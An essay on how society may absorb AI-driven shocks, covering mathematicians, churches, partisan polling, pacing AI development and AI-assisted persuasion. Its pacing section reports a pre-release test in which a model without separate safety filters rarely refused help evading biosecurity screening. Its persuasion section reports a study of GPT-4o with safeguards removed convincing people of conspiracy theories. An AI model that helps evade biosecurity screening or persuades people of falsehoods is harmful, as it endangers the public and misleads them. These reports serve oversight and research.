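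People worry about the future of training because younger mathematicians may leave the field. Bessis reports that many are joining AI companies, and says he would probably do the same in their place. If enough of them leave, few will remain to do the digesting that Tao recommends. One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that without adaptation "there's just no more math in 50 years".

The profession has still organised quickly. *End of Civilization News* (2026) noted the June release of a Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met for two days at Harvard, and recommendations appeared in Harvard CMSA's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) by the end of the month. The working groups covered how to evaluate and publish research, how to write proofs that computers can check, and how to work with AI companies. This was far faster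 than the response to industrial accidents in Ogburn's example.

These two changes show signs of compounding, because each weakens a possible response to the other. A mathematician who can no longer hope to prove things first can fall back on understanding them, but proofs that nobody can read make that harder. Mathematicians have so far kept an agreed way to settle disputes, because a computer can check a proof whatever anyone thinks of the company that produced it. They argue about what is worth doing, but hardly at all about which theorems are true. In the terms of Pollak and colleagues, they have had an ontological shock without much epistemic destabilisation. Professions that lack such a checker may have a harder time.

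All this evidence comes from people who chose to write or speak in public. Mathematicians who are calmly carrying on teaching have less reason to publish essays about AI, so a proper survey of the profession could give a quite different picture.

### Physicists

Physicists sound less shaken, though most of their statements come from before the autumn. Chua (2026) reports in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* that young researchers who came to a session at a Denver conference in March 2026 looking for career advice heard philosophy instead. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard told the meeting, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not."

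Others mostly see AI as a way to save time. Abhijit Chakraborty of Virginia Tech told APS News (2026) that it could reduce four or five hours of coding to a 10-to-15-minute chatbot conversation. The physics blog 4gravitons describes an AI system carrying out a significant next step in an existing line of theoretical research for about $1,000. The blogger had followed what such systems can do, so he was not surprised, and he thought the result was little evidence of whether AI could make a field-defining breakthrough.

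The Yale physicist Sarah Demers is leading work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), she argues that part of practising physics does not change with AI, and that physicists would benefit from saying clearly what it is. She also limits her own use of AI, refusing to let it write her emails.

Physicists may be calmer than mathematicians because they have lost less of their work to AI, not because they differ in temperament. A great deal of physics depends on experiments that AI cannot yet speed up much. Their calm is therefore weak evidence about how they would react if AI made a major discovery in physics.

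### Churches and new spiritual groups

Churches did much to help societies absorb earlier shocks, and the Catholic Church took a position on AI early. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than another form of it, because human intelligence belongs to a person with a body, relationships and a soul. That May the new pope, Leo XIV, said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with an encyclical on workers, and because AI now posed similar challenges to human dignity and labour.

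This absorbs the new by fitting it into old categories, much as theologians did with America and later with evolution. It also protects believers very effectively from ontological shock, because if being a person depends on having a soul and not on performance, no AI achievement can threaten the distinction between people and machines. The same view would make it hard to respond if good evidence appeared that some AI system could suffer. An official document is also weak evidence of what ordinary Catholics believe.

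New spiritual groups have also formed around AI. Pollak and colleagues describe online communities that share images of spirals and believe that AI is awakening. They draw on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who found that people usually need months of practice before a god or spirit feels real, because they have to imagine both sides of the relationship. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately, and there is no pastor or congregation to notice if something goes wrong. Users then post what they and the chatbot have written, others adopt it, and some of it may end up in the training data of later models.

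This resembles the beginnings of what Wallace called a revitalization movement, with visions, followers and a new worldview. Most such groups probably stay small, and Pollak and colleagues say it is unclear how far the online activity reflects anything offline. They think society could break up into isolated pairs of one person and one AI, settle into many small subcultures, or eventually reorganise its institutions around new shared concepts. They do not estimate how likely each outcome is.

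### AI and party politics

Views on evolution became tied to political identity in the United States. The same could happen with AI, though for several years it did not. According to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of a Pew analysis, Republicans had been somewhat more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but by June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

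More recent polls suggest that a gap is opening in the other direction. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), the figures were 76% and 54%. Two polls by different pollsters with different samples cannot establish a trend. But the change would make sense, because President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, and voters often follow their party's leaders.

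Democrats and Republicans still agree on a good deal about AI. Labow found that similar shares of each wanted the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, and that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle the issue. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Respondents also judged whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. AI regulation divided the parties least, but the gap was still 65 points, and the answers probably reflected feelings about the two politicians more than views about AI.

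So far the partisan division over AI is mostly about what the government should do. A division over whether to believe discoveries made by AI would matter more for absorption. People's trust in a discovery would then depend largely on their party, as belief in evolution does now. Pollsters could look for this by asking the same people every year whether they would trust such a discovery, and checking whether those who change their answers are moving towards the rest of their party.

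## Whether decision-makers can speed up absorption or slow the shocks

Pollsters can take years to find out whether trust in AI discoveries is dividing along party lines, but officials may have to act on a discovery within days. The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how much a few days can matter.

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites at once. After several days of argument he chose a naval blockade instead. The blockade gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down, and the crisis ended after thirteen days.

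In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times as fast, to illustrate a century of progress in a decade. The crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

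This is one participant's guess about what might have happened. Delay was also dangerous, because Soviet crews were preparing more missiles while the Americans talked, but few people would want to make such a decision in 20 minutes.

### Why governments neglect problems and then over-correct

Governments were short of attention long before AI. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) examines records of American hearings, laws, budgets, news coverage and public opinion from 1945 to the end of the century. It finds that policy on most subjects hardly changes for long periods and then changes in bursts.

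Their explanation starts with individuals, who can think about only a few things at a time and usually turn to whatever has stirred their emotions. Governments partly escape this limit by giving routine matters to separate agencies. But large changes generally need the president, Congress or the courts, which can handle only a few subjects at once. Meanwhile, policy on the neglected subjects fits the world less and less well. By the time a disaster or angry voters force politicians to look at one of them, a small adjustment is no longer enough. Politicians then often give too much weight to whatever they had been ignoring.

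Collecting more information does little to help decision-makers, because agencies, lobbyists, think tanks and academics already supply more than anyone could read. The hard part is choosing what to pay attention to. A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may get none when many other problems are pressing. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died on the roads in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than had died in the attacks. Even so, most people would have been horrified by a proposal to move money from counter-terrorism to road safety.

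Compression would make this problem much worse. Suppose a legislature can thoroughly revise five policies a year and twenty need regular revision, so each waits four years. If the world starts to change ten times as fast, each policy will miss forty years' worth of change at the old pace before the legislature returns to it, and the revision will have to be correspondingly larger.

Jones and Baumgartner are fairly optimistic about democracies because they think voters and rival institutions eventually force governments to correct their errors. Their evidence comes from decades when those corrections usually came soon enough.

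### Acting on a false claim and ignoring a true one

A government that hears a radical claim can overreact by changing course over a claim that turns out to be false, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. It can also underreact by carrying on as before when the claim is true.

Trying harder to avoid one mistake usually makes the other more likely. Suppose an AI system produces evidence that a common food additive damages fertility. Let p be the probability that this is true, M the harm done if officials ignore a true warning, and F the cost of banning a harmless additive. A ban has the lower expected cost when

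p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If failing to ban a harmful additive does nine times as much damage as banning a safe one, officials should ban an additive whenever the probability that it is harmful is above 10%. When the probability is just above 10%, almost nine in ten bans will prove needless. The policy may still be right, but people who have lived through several needless bans may stop listening to warnings.

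The formula assumes that a ban prevents all the harm and that everyone agrees on the costs. In practice manufacturers would bear most of F and families most of M, so they would probably disagree about both.

Officials can also wait for better evidence, which makes sense if little harm will happen in the meantime, or impose a ban that lapses after a year unless they renew it. The temporary ban lowers F, because a mistake does less harm when it is easy to undo. Both approaches work less well if ten more claims arrive during the year and the same few laboratories have to test them all.

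Decision-makers can improve their chances by slowing or staggering the shocks, using AI to understand them faster, keeping separate shocks from becoming bundled, and preparing institutions in advance.

### Slowing or staggering the shocks

Judging by the backlog model, slowing the shocks could help a great deal. If people learn at the same rate, spacing shocks eight years apart instead of four lowers the peak backlog from 7.7 shocks to 4.1. Japan's Meiji government similarly spread out its reforms, making several voluntary before making them compulsory.

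Delaying every shock by the same amount only gives officials and testers some warning. If each new AI model reaches the public a month late, models still arrive as often as before, so the backlog of unabsorbed shocks is no smaller.

The US has moved towards this kind of early access. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

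Outside testers already do something similar. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says its staff received OpenAI's model on 26 October, 22 days before the public did. They found that a version without its separate safety filters rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a second line of defence.

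Specialists could therefore find and fix a fault they knew how to look for in three weeks, but a school needs longer than that to change how it teaches, as does a court to decide what counts as evidence.

#### Proposals to pace AI development

Slowing development itself would do more. In July 2026, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

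People in the field disagree about what such a system should limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would adopt common limits on loss, and each would promise not to pass the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could keep improving its models through it without exceeding the limit.

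Another option is to restrict how much computing power companies use to make models more capable, but this would give them a reason to relabel that work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore proposes a broad definition, which may count some harmless work as capabilities research but is less likely to miss work that speeds up AI. The definition still leaves room for safety research and some product development.

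Competition is the main obstacle to all these plans. Each company might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing. But it can gain by racing if its rivals slow down, and it loses by slowing down if they race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary, but that any company would lose too much by slowing down alone. An agreement among American companies would leave the same problem between countries.

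Pacing would also help absorption only indirectly. Limits like Pachocki's depend on whether companies can control their models, and a company could meet that condition while the public was still far from adjusting. OpenAI addressed absorption more directly in June 2026, when it proposed an international body that could slow development "so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. To use resilience as a condition, such a body would need to measure how far a society had adjusted, and existing surveys are far from adequate for that.

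Companies could also stagger the release of discoveries instead of models. OpenAI could have released its hundreds of mathematical papers in batches over several months, which would have given mathematicians more time to read them and done little harm to anyone else. But a company that waits may lose the credit to a rival. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI were working on the same conjecture.

### Using AI to speed up understanding

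If a society absorbed shocks twice as fast, its backlog would shrink as much as if shocks arrived half as often, and no useful discovery would be delayed. An AI model might help people absorb shocks faster because it can answer each person's doubts at any hour and at very little cost.

The best evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories. Talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in them by about 20% in a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, and their later paper, *Just the Facts* (2026), investigates why.

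In the first study, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model restated the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the belief with GPT-4 and rated their confidence again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
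|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| People know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The exchange is presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI must persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. In a second study of 903 people, using the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

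These results are evidence against the worry that people will hold on to their beliefs when an AI argues with them. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even among those with fairly low trust, the conversation reduced belief by nearly 11 points more than an unrelated one did. The effect was also substantial among people whose friends and family also believed the theory.

The effect is still modest. In the second study, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it, so most became less sure of their theory but did not reject it. Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after the conversation, and the first study could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points between versions. Everyone in the study had agreed to take part in online research, whereas the most stubborn people may never start such a conversation,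 particularly if their party or church has told them not to trust AI.

#### AI that persuades people of false things

AI can also be persuasive when it is wrong. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model was about as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

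In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate. A government or company could therefore use AI to speed up agreement without helping people understand the issue any better.

#### How well AI judges research

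Before anyone can explain a radical new discovery to the public, someone has to judge whether it is right and important, and AI is much less reliable at that than at explaining.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the 50% expected from guessing, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

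With so few pairs of proposals, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised this figure by having them talk in pairs, then kept only confident judgements and pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. The models had no such discussion, so the comparison somewhat favours the researchers.

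Other tests suggest that AI does better once someone has set the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites broader analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" surpassed that of human experts. In the paper's own test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

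*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers similar evidence. Six models received the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the study compared with what scientists published in 2026. The models proposed the same broad directions as the scientists but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper, so the models had probably not found opportunities that scientists had missed.

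An official could therefore reasonably ask an AI to design a test of a surprising claim or check the calculations behind it. It is riskier to ask which of fifty surprising claims deserves the government's attention this month. Governments already make that choice badly, according to Jones and Baumgartner, and it is where they most need help. But AI's abilities are improving quickly, and a result from August may not hold for long.

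### Keeping a finding apart from a political programme

People sometimes reject a finding because they dislike what they think it would require them to do. If they can accept the finding without accepting a particular programme, they have less reason to resist. Belfast's Presbyterians had tolerated evolution until John Tyndall linked it to a campaign for the authority of science.

A 2003 speech by the American senator James Inhofe is a modern example. Jones and Baumgartner think he was right that the Kyoto treaty would do little to lower temperatures and that climate models were imperfect. But he also called catastrophic global warming a hoax and falsely denied that any meaningful warming had taken place. He presented his opponents' science as part of "an agenda of energy suppression". Some environmentalists had also bundled the science with the policy, treating evidence of warming as proof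 that cutting emissions was feasible and would work.

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this mechanism directly in an experiment. Republicans read the same statement about how much temperatures would rise, paired with one of two proposed policies. When the policy relied on the free market, 55% agreed with the temperature estimate, but only 22% did when the policy was government regulation.

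Governments could apply this by having one body report the evidence and another propose what to do about it. The second could offer several policies that appeal to different parties. If an AI system produced strong evidence that farmed fish suffer, for example, officials could publish it without proposing a ban on fish farming. They could then consult on options such as new methods of slaughter, better labels and subsidies for other foods.

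Separating a finding from a programme is harder when the finding seems to require action. People who accept that fish suffer terribly will find it hard to see the ban as optional. Opponents can also tie a finding to an unpopular programme whatever scientists say, as Darwin's critics in South Carolina did when they linked evolution to separate origins for the human races. Separation may also leave people accepting a finding but doing nothing about it, which is a less visible form of under-reaction.

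Keeping evidence separate from policy also takes time. A government can do this fairly easily if it publishes its evidence in spring and debates its policy in autumn, but if the evidence suggests an immediate danger, it has to announce both on the same day.

### Building slack and variety in advance

Slack is spare capacity, such as judges with free days or laboratories that can take on an urgent test. A standard result in the study of queues shows why it matters. If cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from a case's arrival to a decision is

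1 / (cases the office can handle per month − cases arriving per month)

If an office can handle ten cases a month and receives five, each takes about six days, including the wait. If it receives nine, each takes a month. Adding capacity for two more cases a month cuts that to ten days. An office that looks efficient because its staff are always busy will therefore face long delays when cases arrive faster.

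Variety means having several independent bodies that can examine the same question. Congress has its own budget office because its members don't fully trust the president's. Jones and Baumgartner found in earlier work that when committees' responsibilities overlapped, no single group could control the information that reached Congress. The peace settlements of 1555 and 1648 also relied on variety, by allowing different territories to keep different churches.

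MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare before AI speeds up further, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and by starting work on laws for digital beings and for resources in space. They also want officials to test AI tools for negotiation and advice, and to remove rules that make it hard for governments to use advanced AI.

They reject leaving all this to more capable AI later, because some problems will arrive before such systems do and some agreements are possible only in advance. For example, a country has little reason to promise to share power once it is clearly ahead.

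Preparing is difficult because nobody knows which shocks will come, and spare capacity looks wasteful until one does. A government under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut that capacity first. Officials may also prepare for a repeat of the last emergency. General preparations, such as training more judges, avoid this mistake but are harder to justify to voters.

A wider variety of sources also gives officials more to sort through, when sorting is already their main problem. In the sixteenth century, rival authorities on doctrine made disputes harder to settle. Competing bodies help most when they share a way to resolve disagreements, as mathematicians do with computer-checked proofs.

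### Who benefits and who controls the pace

| Response | Whom it mainly helps | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Officials and testers | AI companies and their home governments |
| Pacing AI development | Both officials and the public | The same companies and governments |
| Explanation by AI | The public, and officials on checkable questions | Companies that train the models |
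| Separating findings from programmes | The public | Scientists, journalists and politicians |
| Slack and variety | Officials first, the public later | Legislatures that pay for them |

Early access could even widen the gap between officials and everyone else. For example, if a government learns a month before the public that a model can do most legal work, it can prepare its courts while law students, unaware of this, keep paying their fees.

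Slowing AI-driven discovery also delays its benefits. If AI would soon help produce a treatment that saved 50,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to 100,000 deaths that the treatment could have prevented. Such losses are easy to overlook, because nobody can name the people a missing drug would have saved. A narrow limit on AI research that exempted medical work would delay fewer benefits, but companies could evade it more easily.

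Some of the responses conflict. Pacing requires a small number of companies and governments to make an agreement and keep it, but variety requires more of them. Removing bureaucracy helps officials act quickly, but some bureaucratic steps give outsiders time to object, as the notice period before the American vaccine meeting did. An AI that could explain discoveries better might also have to be more capable, and a pacing agreement would delay more capable AI.

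For now, a few companies and the US government control the pace of AI development. OpenAI paused a large training run in 2026, restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, and continued to hold back some smaller runs. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks that year to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's two models.

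The public can judge these decisions only if it knows what is happening inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk staff have.

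But openness about the pace of research can conflict with controlling that pace. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment, saying it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders to take a good deal on trust. METR was at least free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

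Most countries have no company that can train a leading model, so as things stand, others would choose the pace for them. The people who signed Pacing the Frontier wanted an international effort but addressed their request to the US government.
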